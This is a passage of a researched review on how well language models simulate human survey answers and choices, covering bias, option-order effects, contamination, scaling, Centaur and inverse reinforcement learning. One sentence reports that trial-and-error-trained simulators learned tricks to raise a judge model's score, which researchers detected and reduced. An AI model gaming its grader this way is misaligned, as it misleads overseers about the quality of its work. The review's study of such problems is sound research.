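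This pattern arises partly because a model that isn't told which country to consider defaults to answers typical of the few rich countries where most of its training text comes from. Naming the country in the prompt can correct much of this, as it did with the European Social Survey.

The remaining errors seem to come from missing knowledge, which better prompts can't supply. Even Claude Fable 5.2, one of the newest models, was less accurate on African and Latin American polls than on polls overall.

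Wang and colleagues note that 37% of the world's population had never been online and that some cultures pass on their knowledge mainly by speech. More text from the internet won't necessarily help models predict what these people think or do, so better predictions probably depend on new surveys and interviews.

### Flattering answers to personality questionnaires

People often describe themselves favorably on personality tests, and models do too. Aadesh Salecha and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Display Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Big Five Personality Surveys*, varied how many questions a model received at once. With more questions in the prompt, the models described themselves as more outgoing and less anxious. Llama 3's scores moved by 0.98 human standard deviations and GPT-4's by 1.20, which is enough to move an average person past about 88% of the population.

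The team argues that a longer list makes it easier to recognise a personality test, and that the models then give the answers people admire. Shuffling or rewording the questions didn't remove the effect. Reversing the questions, so that agreement became the less admirable answer, reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. A habit of agreeing with everything therefore can't be the whole cause.

This bias toward flattering answers comes mostly from how researchers ask. The model's answers changed when only the number of questions did, so they can't reflect one fixed view. The model was also describing itself, and a model that calls itself calm may still correctly predict that a particular nurse is anxious. The bias becomes a problem when researchers treat those answers as a typical person's, because people's questionnaire answers are already somewhat flattering and a model's can be even more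 flattering.

The obvious first remedy is to ask the questions one at a time. Training on human data may also help. Ye and colleagues trained a model called Chiron this way, and its personality measurements showed fewer of the biases that make questionnaires misleading. Salecha's team tested models from 2024 or earlier and found that the bias was generally larger in the newer ones, so there is little reason to assume that it disappears as models improve.

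### Wording and the order of options

GPT-3.5's answers about its politics are the clearest example of an apparent opinion that depended on the order of the answer options. In one of the 14 studies that Park and colleagues repeated, the model answered that it was strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs. When the researchers reversed the options, it answered that it was liberal in 99.3% of runs. Anyone who had used only one order would have reported a firm political leaning.

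In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner gave dozens of models questions from a US Census Bureau survey. The models tended to favour answers in particular positions, such as the option labelled "A". When the researchers randomised the order of the options, the answers were spread almost evenly among them.

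An even spread of answers can look like agreement with a particular group. Suppose a model always picks option A, and researchers swap the order of the two answers half the time. The model will choose each answer 50% of the time. If one group of people splits 52/48 and another splits 80/20, the total variation distance between the model's answers and the group's is 0.02 for the first group and 0.30 for the second. The model seems to represent the first group well, although its choices don't depend on what the question or the answers say.

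In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that small changes in wording also affected ChatGPT's answers when it answered as Americans described in the prompt. Even the same prompt gave significantly different results three months later. ChatGPT's average ratings of social and political groups were close to those in a real survey, so checking only the averages wouldn't have revealed this inconsistency. As Madden notes, the answers also varied too little, which makes conclusions drawn from them look more precise than they are.

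Newer models are much more consistent when they choose between gambles. Mikaelson and colleagues swapped the order of the options, reworded the prompt and added irrelevant sentences. Swapping the order had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it moved Claude Opus 5's point of indifference by 0.95 tokens. These figures measure how far the answers moved, so Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although Mikaelson and colleagues call it the most stable in their preprint. Ge and colleagues also found that order hardly affected reasoning models but strongly affected conversational ones.

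Mikaelson and colleagues attribute this steadiness to newer models calculating the expected value, which is the same however someone words the gamble. People do respond to wording, so a model that becomes more consistent can also become less accurate at simulating them.

Context still has a large effect on models' choices when there is nothing to calculate. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. Some prompts presented the purchase as a pleasure, others as a practical necessity. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the purchase was presented as a pleasure. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect.

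People shift in the same direction, and someone who mentions wanting a treat has given a good reason to suggest the nicer jam. But the models only partly resemble people. According to the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, people who think of a purchase as a pleasure care less about price and more about quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both changes. A shop that used such a model to predict how customers would react to a new advertisement might learn that more of them would buy the premium jam, but misjudge how many would keep buying it after a price rise.

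Randomising the order of options and averaging over several wordings takes little effort and removes much of the accidental variation. It can't create an opinion where the model has none, as the evenly spread answers to the census questions show. Base models aren't a dependable fix either, because their spread-out predictions fit well when the public is divided but are poor overall.

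## Do high scores show understanding or recall?

Recall can't explain all of the high scores, because models also forecast results that became public only after their training ended. But the scores are much weaker evidence that a model understands why people act as they do, or could predict what they would do if conditions changed.

An argument from a high score to understanding rests on three premises:

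1. The model had not already seen the answers.
2. The task represents the ability that matters.
3. Success on the test carries over to new cases.

Suppose a school tests swimming with a written exam. A pupil who gets full marks may have seen the questions beforehand, may know a lot about swimming but be unable to swim, or may be able to swim only in a warm, calm pool.

### Has the model seen the answers?

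Contamination is the presence of test questions or study results in a model's training data. It is a form of leakage, which *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes as anything that lets a model use information it shouldn't have. Social science benchmarks are especially prone to contamination because the results of surveys and experiments also appear in news reports, textbooks and Wikipedia. Even if the training data doesn't include a benchmark's question about a runaway train, it may include a description of how most people answer it.

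Contamination matters when a score is supposed to show how a model would do on questions nobody has asked yet, but not when someone only wants to know how Americans answered a poll in 2019. Few researchers check for it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 53 studies that compared models with human participants, only one of which tested the models on new scenarios.

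The simplest check is to ask a model what it remembers. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on their memory of four well-known psychological questionnaires. When the researchers hid the most important word in a questionnaire item, GPT-5 supplied it 79% of the time, compared with an average of 39% for all the models. They also asked each model to write out items given only the questionnaire's name and an item number, then scored how similar the result was to the original. GPT-5 scored 0.56, while the average model scored 0.31, no better than a short definition of the trait the item measures (0.32).

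Han and colleagues also count it as contamination when a model can identify which trait an item measures, or can choose answers that produce a target score. Most models identified the traits almost perfectly. But anyone who knows that reserved people are introverted could do the same with a questionnaire they had never seen, so these results may show knowledge of psychology rather than memory of the test.

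Recall tests for published studies have a similar weakness. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), researchers gave a model a paper's reference and main claim, without the data, and asked for the effect size. They flagged a study as possibly contaminated if the model's answer was within 0.05 SD units of the published effect. A model that forecasts well would often come that close without recalling the result. In Vivalt's study of economics experiments, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 on results released after its training, so the same rule would have flagged nearly half of its forecasts.

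*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that models can write out some passages word for word even though those passages never appeared in that form in their training data, so reciting a test question doesn't prove that a model was trained on it. It also found that a model can almost completely forget a small amount of contamination as training continues, so a model that did see test questions during training may not have an inflated score.

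Researchers can also change the questions, as Ullman did with the false-belief stories. *LastingBench* (2025) describes a method that writes a similar counterpart for each question and tests whether the model is more confident about the originals. This can catch a model that learned a paraphrase of the question, which a search for matching text would miss. But *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) points out that small differences in wording can change the result. In surveys, people may also answer a reworded question differently, so researchers need new human data before they can score the altered version.

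Statistical methods look for traces of training in the probabilities a model gives to text. One of them, dataset inference, compares the suspected questions with similar questions that the model can't have seen. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three such methods on 25 models in cases where the right answer was known. Only 201 of 335 checks (60%) were correct, while random guessing would get about half of yes-or-no checks right.

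Dataset inference was correct in 28 of 32 checks in the easiest setting, because the researchers had a set of unseen text that closely matched the text being checked. When the two sets differed in style or subject, the method gave false signs of training. Few social science benchmarks have a matched set. For example, nobody kept back a second batch of MMLU's sociology questions for this purpose. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reasoning models are even harder to check, since further training by trial and error can hide the traces of earlier training on a benchmark.

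The most convincing way to distinguish understanding from recall is to test models on results that nobody had published when their training ended. Ashokkumar and colleagues did this for their survey experiments, and Vivalt did it with stricter rules for newer models. This is getting harder because, as Hewitt explains in an article by Stanford University (2025), newer models have trained on more recent studies and may search the web during the test. Researchers may need an archive of studies that have never been online.

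A related design compares versions of a model from before and after a study came out. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* includes this comparison for two model families. If the later version does no better, memory probably isn't helping it. If it does better, it could be using memory or just be a better model.

### Does the task represent the ability?

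People who build simulations often check them by comparing simulated answers with real ones. They hope that a simulation that gives realistic answers will also show how people would respond to a new message or policy. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests whether that hope is justified.

Li and Ji used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw either one of 11 interventions about climate change or none. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and how much of a tedious task people would do to have up to eight trees planted. Three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, simulated each participant from a profile. Li and Ji compared the models with two ordinary regressions trained on real participants' answers. All errors are in points on a 0 to 100 scale.

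| | Average error in a person's answers | Average error in a treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3–26.1 | 8.7–9.4 |
| Regressions | 23.0–23.7 | 4.3–4.4 |

The models' answers were almost as realistic as the regressions', but their estimates of treatment effects were about twice as far off. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10.

When the prompt included real answers from six similar people, all three models gave their most realistic answers, but the error in the treatment effects rose in eight of nine comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions about tree planting, it rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A team with no experimental results to check against would have chosen this prompt for its realism. A different prompt, which told the model to reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their actions, reduced the error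 in eight of nine comparisons but did not consistently make the answers more realistic.

The correlation of 0.10 probably understates the true relationship, because the average country had only about 80 people in each group. If their answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone would typically shift a measured effect by about 4 points, enough to hide part of any real pattern. But this noise can't explain why the models did so much worse than the regressions, because it affected both. The more serious limits are that the models were small and old, and that every experiment was about climate change. Li and Ji also found no consistent relationship in two further climate experiments.

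In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated participants would lead a researcher to the same conclusion as the original study, a harder task than giving realistic answers. They rebuilt 12 classic studies, including the guessing game and Solomon Asch's 1946 study of first impressions, had ten models take part, and ran the original statistical tests on the models' answers.

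Their main score starts from π, the probability that an effect is real given the data, if real and not real were equally likely beforehand. With πₕ for the human data and πₘ for the model's, the score for one test is

S = πₕπₘ + (1 − πₕ)(1 − πₘ)

The score is the probability that both sets of data point to the same truth. If πₕ is 0.95 and πₘ is 0.90, the score is 0.86. If πₕ stays the same but πₘ is only 0.10, the score falls to 0.14.

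The best overall score was 0.497, from Gemini 3 Flash when its prompts gave participants' demographics. A simulation with completely inconclusive data would score 0.5, because its πₘ would be 0.5 on every test. So 0.497 is not high alignment, though Liu and colleagues call it that. A second score measures whether the effects also have the right size, with 1 for a perfect match, and no model reached 0.3.

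These studies are famous, so the models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of their results. The low scores show that such contamination doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce a finding when it plays a participant. But most of the ten models were small or cheap, and stronger ones may do better.

Another of the benchmark's conclusions, that mixing all ten models gives one of the worst overall scores, looks unreliable. Liu and colleagues report an overall score of about 0.26 for the mixture, but it scored higher than that in each of the three areas that make up the total, and an average can't be lower than all the scores in it.

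### Will success carry over to new cases?

Hullman and colleagues argue that past agreement with human data can justify using simulations to explore but not to confirm. A researcher who is exploring might simulate fifty versions of a study, pick the three most promising and run those with people. A researcher who is confirming treats the simulated answers themselves as evidence about people.

Small prediction errors can produce a false finding. Suppose members of two political parties both give $20 to a charity on average, and a model predicts $21 for one party and $19 for the other. Each error is only $1 and they average out to zero, but the simulation shows a $2 difference between the parties that doesn't exist. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which a model's labels were 90% accurate but produced an estimate that was off by about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true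 value only about 40% of the time.

Simulations are also limited as a way to explore which interventions might work. In the 156 experiments that Cui and colleagues simulated, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. If 10 of 100 possible interventions work, a model with both of these rates would flag about 8 of the 10 that work and 75 of the 90 that don't. About one in ten of the flagged interventions would work, which is no better than picking at random. A significant result in a simulation is therefore very weak evidence by itself, though ranking the interventions by predicted effect could still help.

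For confirmation, Hullman and colleagues recommend combining the model's predictions with a human sample. In the simplest case, the estimate of a population average is

H − λ(Mₕ − Mₛ)

H is the sample's average answer, Mₕ is the model's average prediction for the same people, and Mₛ is its average prediction for a much larger set of simulated people. The weight λ is larger when the model's predictions are more informative. Suppose 200 people give an average answer of 3.2, and the model predicts 3.6 for them and 3.5 for 10,000 simulated people who resemble the whole population. With λ at 1, the estimate is 3.2 + (3.5 − 3.6), or 3.1. The model's predictions are too high, but this error cancels out because the estimate uses only the difference between them. That difference suggests the 200 people were slightly more favourable than the public as a whole.

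So far the benefit has been small. In one study, combining 100,000 predicted decisions with 10,000 human ones was at most as precise as using 11,275 human decisions. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) develops similar corrections that keep the estimated treatment effect unbiased in randomised experiments.

Researchers can also select test cases at random so that a model's accuracy on them carries over to untested cases. For example, they could list 200 versions of a bargaining game, with different stakes and numbers of players, and run a random 40 with people. The model's accuracy on those 40 is then a fair estimate of its accuracy on the other 160, even if it has memorised some of the 200. The estimate doesn't apply to games that aren't on the list.

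### Knowledge measured in human data

Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, propose a measure of how much a model already knows about a task. They train an ordinary statistical algorithm on more and more real cases until it predicts as well as the model does. The number of cases it needs is the model's equivalent sample size:

N* = the smallest N for which e(N) ≤ e(model)

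Here e(N) is the algorithm's average error after training on N people. This count measures how well a model predicts individuals from their characteristics, while Bang and colleagues' count of survey respondents measures how well a model estimates a whole population's answers.

Gao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households, using data released 18 months after the model's knowledge cutoff. The sample sizes in the table are lower bounds at 95% confidence and vary by algorithm.

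| Outcome | GPT-4's error | Equivalent sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a home | 24% wrong | At least 590 to 676 |
| Drinking alcohol | 40% wrong | At least 41 to 59 |
| Hourly wage | Typically off by $12.50 | At least 17 to 20 |
| Smoking | 23% wrong | At least 1 |

GPT-4 was about equally accurate at predicting home ownership and smoking, but its knowledge was equivalent to data from hundreds of people for home ownership and possibly from none for smoking. Accuracy alone hides this difference because smoking can be predicted fairly accurately with very little data. An algorithm trained on one person can only assume that everyone is like that person. If 12% of people smoke, it will be right 79% of the time on average (1 − 2 × 0.12 × 0.88), which is better than GPT-4's 77%.

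The measure shows how useful a model's knowledge is, but not what kind of knowledge. GPT-4 may predict home ownership well because it has learned that older, married people with good incomes tend to own homes. An algorithm trained on data from 600 people would learn the same pattern. If a change in lending rules kept most young families from buying homes, both would keep predicting from the old pattern.

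### Is prediction enough?

Researchers disagree about whether a model that predicts well by relying only on such patterns understands anything. Some hold that understanding is just reliable prediction in new cases. In 2017, Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall urged psychologists to choose prediction over explanation, because the field had produced many explanations that fitted old data but predicted new data badly. People often judge each other by how well they predict, and would say that a shopkeeper who always knows what her customers will buy understands them, even if she can't say how she does it.

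Others say understanding requires a correct account of causes. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (2026) cites philosophers with related views on both sides. Daniel Wilkenfeld treats understanding as a kind of compression, the ability to work out a great deal from a compact picture of a subject. Michael Strevens holds that understanding something requires grasping a correct explanation of it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) takes the stricter view of models, and Bickley warns that a persuasive forecast may come from matching patterns. Madden asks whether training a model to reproduce survey results makes it a better general model of behaviour or only a more specialised mimic. The dispute over Centaur is partly about the same question.

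The best argument for requiring a model to know causes is that a pattern can stop holding once somebody acts on it. In Li and Ji's data, people who believed more strongly in climate change earned only slightly more trees (a correlation of 0.11), and an intervention's effect on belief was almost unrelated to its effect on tree planting (−0.03). In GPT-4o-mini's simulation, the correlation between belief and action was much higher, at 0.39. When the model reasoned from values to beliefs to actions, that correlation rose to 0.75, and the one between the interventions' effects on belief and on tree planting rose to 0.82. A campaigner who trusted the simulation would pick the message that raised belief most and expect it to increase tree planting too.

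The same result also gives the other side some support. Reasoning from values to actions produced the least realistic link between belief and behaviour, but the most accurate predictions of treatment effects overall. Requiring a correct account of causes is also a demanding standard for people, since social scientists still argue about the causes of many effects they can predict.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a new case. Someone who equates understanding with prediction would accept as evidence a model's forecasts on many topics, if they were made before anyone knew the results and were more accurate than those of simple methods and human experts. Vivalt's forecasts meet part of this standard, but most of the experiments were of familiar kinds, and there were no expert forecasts for comparison. If new cases include places and policies unlike anything in the training data,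 a model would need to get many causes right to pass, and the two sides would want much the same test.

People who think understanding requires a grasp of causes would still want more than a good average score. They would want a model's predictions to change when a cause changes and to stay the same when something irrelevant does. Asking the model for its reasons isn't enough, because its explanations can leave out parts of the prompt that affected the answer, as Hullman and colleagues note. Li and Ji ran a small test of how predictions respond to changes by rewriting three of the interventions. When they reversed the argument of a message about the scientific consensus, GPT-4o-mini's predicted effect on belief fell by about 4.5 points, as it should. Its predictions for tree planting rose after some edits and fell after others, and didn't consistently track how persuasive the text was.

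## Do larger models and special training close the gaps?

Larger models are better at predicting most human answers and choices, but progress is slow for some biases, for countries that English-language websites rarely mention, and for changes over many years. Training on records of human behaviour makes a model's answers vary more like people's answers do, but it often makes the model less accurate about individuals.

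### How error falls with compute

*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models improve with compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The study tested 85 base models with the same design, trained on the same collection of web text using 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations each.

One task was to predict how narrowly defined groups in 17 countries and territories answered the World Values Survey. Another was to predict participants' next choices in Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments. For the third, the models received people's earlier answers from Americans' Changing Lives, a study that has followed the same people since 1986, and predicted their answers in 2019. On all three, error fell with compute in roughly this way:

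log(L) = α + β log(C)

L is the error, C is the compute, α is a constant, and β is negative. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes the same percentage of the remaining error. If β is −0.1, ten times the compute leaves 79% of the error, and halving the error takes about a thousand times the compute.

Compute accounted for 97% of the variation in error on Psych-101, 88% on the long-running study and 85% on the World Values Survey. These percentages measure how steadily models improve with compute, not how fast. Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 larger open models, and the best predicted 65% of the 2019 answers correctly. They estimate that gaining another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times the compute, and that accuracy would never pass about 77%. Some of that limit probably comes from the data, since a person's answers up to 2011 can't reveal a later illness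 or divorce.

### Where size helps least

Ziems and colleagues expect no improvement from scale alone on at least a third of the Psych-101 experiments. Some of these measure risk aversion, the tendency to prefer a safe option to a gamble. More compute also didn't reduce the error on another, in which participants choose between slot machines with related payouts, so a win on one machine is a clue about the others.

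The team then trained small models directly on Psych-101. On four of the five weakest tasks, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) had no clear advantage over models with 1 billion or fewer. The models may not be missing anything they could learn, because a person's attitude to risk can change from one session to the next, and no model can predict that from the transcript.

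The link between general benchmark scores and accuracy in predicting public opinion also varies by country. These scores accounted for 60% of the variation in models' errors on Canadian opinion, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. A model can therefore improve greatly on general benchmarks without getting much better at predicting opinion in Myanmar. In a sample of the training text, the names of ten Canadian cities appeared 27,107 times, compared with 761 times for ten cities in Myanmar.

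In the controlled tests, error on Myanmar fell steadily with compute, and Ziems and colleagues estimate that 83 times the compute could bring it close to zero. Their estimate extends a straight line to zero, but under the formula above, error shrinks by the same percentage each time compute doubles and never reaches zero. If the slope they report (−0.25) is the formula's β, 83 times the compute would leave a third of the error.

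### Do these trends apply to today's largest models?

Forecasts from the controlled tests are a rough guide at best. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. By that rule, the open model that did best on the 2019 answers used about 7 × 10²³ operations, roughly 7,000 times as many as the largest controlled test. Ziems and colleagues cite a similar forecast that was accurate at 300 times the compute of the largest test run, but that is a much smaller extrapolation.

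They also tested only base models, and they warn that compute in this first stage of training isn't expected to predict how well leading reasoning models simulate people. Other studies of newer models fit the pattern fairly well. Models have become better at forecasting the results of experiments since GPT-4, but Claude Fable 5.2 is still weaker on African and Latin American polls, and newer models tend to be more rational about gambles than people are. Hu and colleagues also found that SimBench scores rise with the logarithm of a model's size, so each equal gain in score requires a larger increase in size than the last.

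### Centaur

If increasing model size alone closes the gaps slowly, researchers can train a model on what people actually did. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, written out as text. Each transcript gives the instructions and then each choice and its result, for example that the participant pressed B and got 0 points. The paper's model, Centaur, is Llama 3.1 70B trained to predict these choices.

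The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice a person made, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and psychologists' specialised models 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama in experiments with a new cover story, with a third option, and on logical reasoning, which Psych-101 leaves out.

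SimBench is a harder test because its questions are very different from laboratory tasks. Centaur scored 8.54 on it, while the same base model with ordinary assistant training scored 16.56.

### The dispute over Centaur

The critique *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that the tests weren't severe enough, that Centaur lacks the basic limits of human cognition, and that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it. Bowers (2025), a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, reported that Centaur sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly and could respond accurately in one millisecond when asked to. People usually remember about seven digits, as O'Grady (2025) notes in the *Science* article *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*.

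These results don't contradict Centaur's good scores, because ordinary memory experiments don't use lists of 256 digits. But Binz suggests using Centaur to plan new experiments, and a researcher who wanted to try much longer lists could get a very wrong prediction with no warning.

Predicting the next choice may also be easier than it looks. Someone who has pressed B nine times will probably press it again, whatever the experiment is about, and *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises a similar suspicion. In a stricter test, the model plays a whole session, with its own earlier choices as the record. Binz and colleagues ran this test on three kinds of task and got realistic results. In a slot-machine task, for example, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people 52.8. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) also tested three tasks and found that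 Centaur's own sessions differed systematically from people's. With so few tasks tested, it is unclear how often Centaur can stand in for a participant.

The two sides are closer on explanation than their argument suggests. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, but also notes that its creators, Binz and colleagues, softened their original claim to have built a unified model of cognition. In their conclusion, they describe turning Centaur into a theory as the next step.

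They also give an example of how Centaur could help. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts had rated. A reasoning model generated the rule that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. This rule fitted the choices much worse than Centaur did (181.7 compared with 72.5, where lower is better). The team looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted and saw that people sometimes followed the best expert against the majority. A rule that weighs both considerations scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and a person can understand it. This is a good answer to the objection about explanation, but not to the one about human limits, because the method works only where Centaur's predictions are right.

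### Training on social science experiments

Psych-101 consists mostly of learning and decision tasks and includes little information about its participants. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected SocSci210, which has 2.9 million responses from 400,491 Americans in 210 experiments, along with the participants' demographics. They trained two small open models on 170 of the experiments and tested the resulting models, called Socrates, on the other 40.

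The table shows the larger model, based on Qwen2.5-14B. Accuracy is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the scale, and distance is the Wasserstein distance on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Prediction for 40 unseen studies | Accuracy on individuals | Distance from human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 61.2% | 0.203 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 0.174 |
| GPT-4o, shown five answers to a similar question | 73.2% | 0.161 |
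| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| Trained to reproduce people's answers | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| Trained to tell different people's answers apart | 74.0% | 0.181 |
| Resampling the real answers | – | 0.125 |

Training to reproduce answers brought the distributions 26% closer to the human ones, though the untrained model had done no better than a uniform guess. But resampling suggests that noise accounts for a distance of about 0.125, and training removed roughly two-thirds of the rest. The same training lowered accuracy on individuals by 3.4 points. The other kind of training showed the model two people's different answers to the same question and rewarded it for preferring the answer of the person it was predicting. It improved accuracy slightly and the distributions less.

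Kolluri and colleagues report a much larger gain, 71%, when a model trained on some conditions of an experiment and predicted the others. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many treatments change answers only a little. A model could come close to the right answers by repeating those from the conditions it trained on, without predicting the treatment's effect.

### Training on conversations

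*OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a broader collection of 21.4 million interactions from 62 datasets, including online discussions, film dialogue and chats with AI systems. The researchers started with a base model because assistant training makes models wordy and agreeable. They first trained it to continue what people wrote, given a description of the speaker. They then trained copies of it on separate tasks by trial and error, and combined the copies' skills in one 8-billion-parameter model, OSim-8B.

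The first stage alone raised the score on the team's 23-task benchmark from 26.9 to 41.1. The final model came first or tied for first on eight tasks, more than any leading commercial model did. These results may partly reflect the training data, which included separate examples from many of the same benchmarks. In a more convincing test, outside the training data, OSim-8B played the user of an AI agent. Its reactions scored 93.2 for realism, compared with 93.5 for real users.

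However, a model that sounds like a person may not give the right mix of opinions. In BehaviorBench, when OSim-8B answered survey questions based on demographics, its answers were 0.90 steps from the human distribution, compared with 0.43 for Centaur and 0.79 for GPT-4.1.

Trial-and-error training also has a weakness when another model judges the results, because the trained model can learn tricks that raise its score. Zhou and colleagues found such tricks and built detectors that reduced them. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), by some of the same researchers, had the judge write criticism as well as give a score. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5.4 on six of ten tasks, including all three theory-of-mind tests, but did worse at playing characters from novels.

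### What imitation costs

BehaviorBench includes both Centaur and Llama 3.3 70B, which is closely related to the model Centaur started from. Comparing them gives a rough idea of what Centaur's training changed.

| BehaviorBench task | Llama 3.3 70B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answer from demographics, correct | 28.4% | 24.7% |
| Same task, distance from human distribution | 1.02 | 0.43 |
| Survey answer from the other 49 answers, correct | 43.9% | 36.1% |
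| Same task, distance from human distribution | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Economics contest, correct | 65.8% | 37.7% |

Centaur has a large advantage in reproducing a population from little information, but the advantage disappears when the model has a person's other answers. The loss of accuracy in economics is large, although Binz and colleagues found no decline on a set of standard benchmarks. The two Socrates models trained to reproduce answers scored 0% in economics, which is worse than random guessing on multiple-choice questions, so they had probably stopped answering in the required form. The larger Socrates model trained to tell people apart scored 70.3%, so the loss depends on the kind of training.

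Some of the lost accuracy on individuals comes from giving varied answers. For people who fit the same description, drawing an answer at random from the correct distribution has twice the expected squared error of always predicting their average. A user who wants the best guess about one person can avoid this extra error by asking the model many times and averaging the answers. Huang and colleagues improved predictions of both individual answers and distributions by training on a wider mix of data, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

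### Does longer reasoning help?

More reasoning before answering made almost no difference to models' scores on SimBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.80 without extended reasoning and 39.46 with it, and o4-mini scored 27.77 at low reasoning effort and 28.99 at high. Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed GPT-4.1's score from 34.55 to 33.11 and DeepSeek-V3's from 32.89 to 33.16. Hu and colleagues suspect that reasoning makes the predictions too rational, because people often answer by quick rules of thumb.

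Kolluri and colleagues got a different result with small models. When Qwen2.5-14B reasoned before answering, its distance from the human distribution fell from 0.205 to 0.166, but its accuracy on individuals barely changed. The results may differ because SimBench asks these models for percentages, whereas Kolluri and colleagues had the model answer separately as each participant. Reasoning may make the answers more varied without helping the model predict which participant would give which answer.

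Evidence on the effect of reasoning in newer models is indirect. In BehaviorBench, GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, predicted players' next moves better than the reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol (off by 18.1 points compared with 22.0) and won more of its guessing games (17% compared with 10%). GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly better at filling in a missing survey answer (48.0% compared with 46.4%). The models differ in much more than reasoning, so this comparison can't isolate its effect.

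Reasoning looks more useful for working out what someone knows. On SimpleToM, the reasoning model o1-preview predicted characters' actions far better than GPT-4o did. Longer reasoning is therefore more likely to help with judging whether a colleague could have seen a mistake than with forecasting a poll.

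## Does safety depend on understanding people?

Safety depends on understanding people when a system has to infer what they want from their behavior, and when a decision depends on people who are far from average. Understanding protects much less against a model that can identify what people want but doesn't act on it.

### Learning what people want from what they do

Nobody can write down everything people care about, so researchers have looked for ways for machines to learn it by watching people. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives every outcome a score, and the machine learns to act in ways that score highly. Inverse reinforcement learning observes a person's actions and infers the reward function that would explain them.

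Working backwards requires an assumption about how people turn wishes into actions. A driver who misses her exit may have changed her mind or may have been distracted, and a system will draw different conclusions depending on which it assumes. Most methods assume either that people always choose the best action or that they usually do, with random slips. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the assumption of random slips as a form of "noisy optimality". For a choice between two options, this is the rule from the candy experiment with one extra number, b:

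P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−bd))

Here d is how much more the person values A than B, and b is how reliably she acts on her values. If b is 0, she chooses at random. If b is very large, she almost always picks the option she values more.

If she picks A 70% of the time, bd must be ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If her b is really 0.5, d is 1.69. A system that sets b to 2 will estimate d at 0.42, a quarter of the true value. It will treat her as nearly indifferent, when she cares a good deal but often picks the wrong option. A model that overestimates how rational people are, as several did with gambles, could make this mistake.

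Getting b wrong is harmless if the only question is which option she prefers, because no error in b changes the order of her preferences (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*).

Assuming the same b for everyone can do harm when a system weighs one person's wishes against another's. Suppose Ana has a b of 2 and picks A 70% of the time, while Ben has a b of 0.5 and picks B 60% of the time. Ana's preference for A is 0.42 and Ben's preference for B is 0.81. A system that assumes b is 2 for both will estimate Ben's preference at 0.20 and choose A for the pair. If strengths of preference can be compared between people, B would have been the better choice.

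### Errors that aren't random

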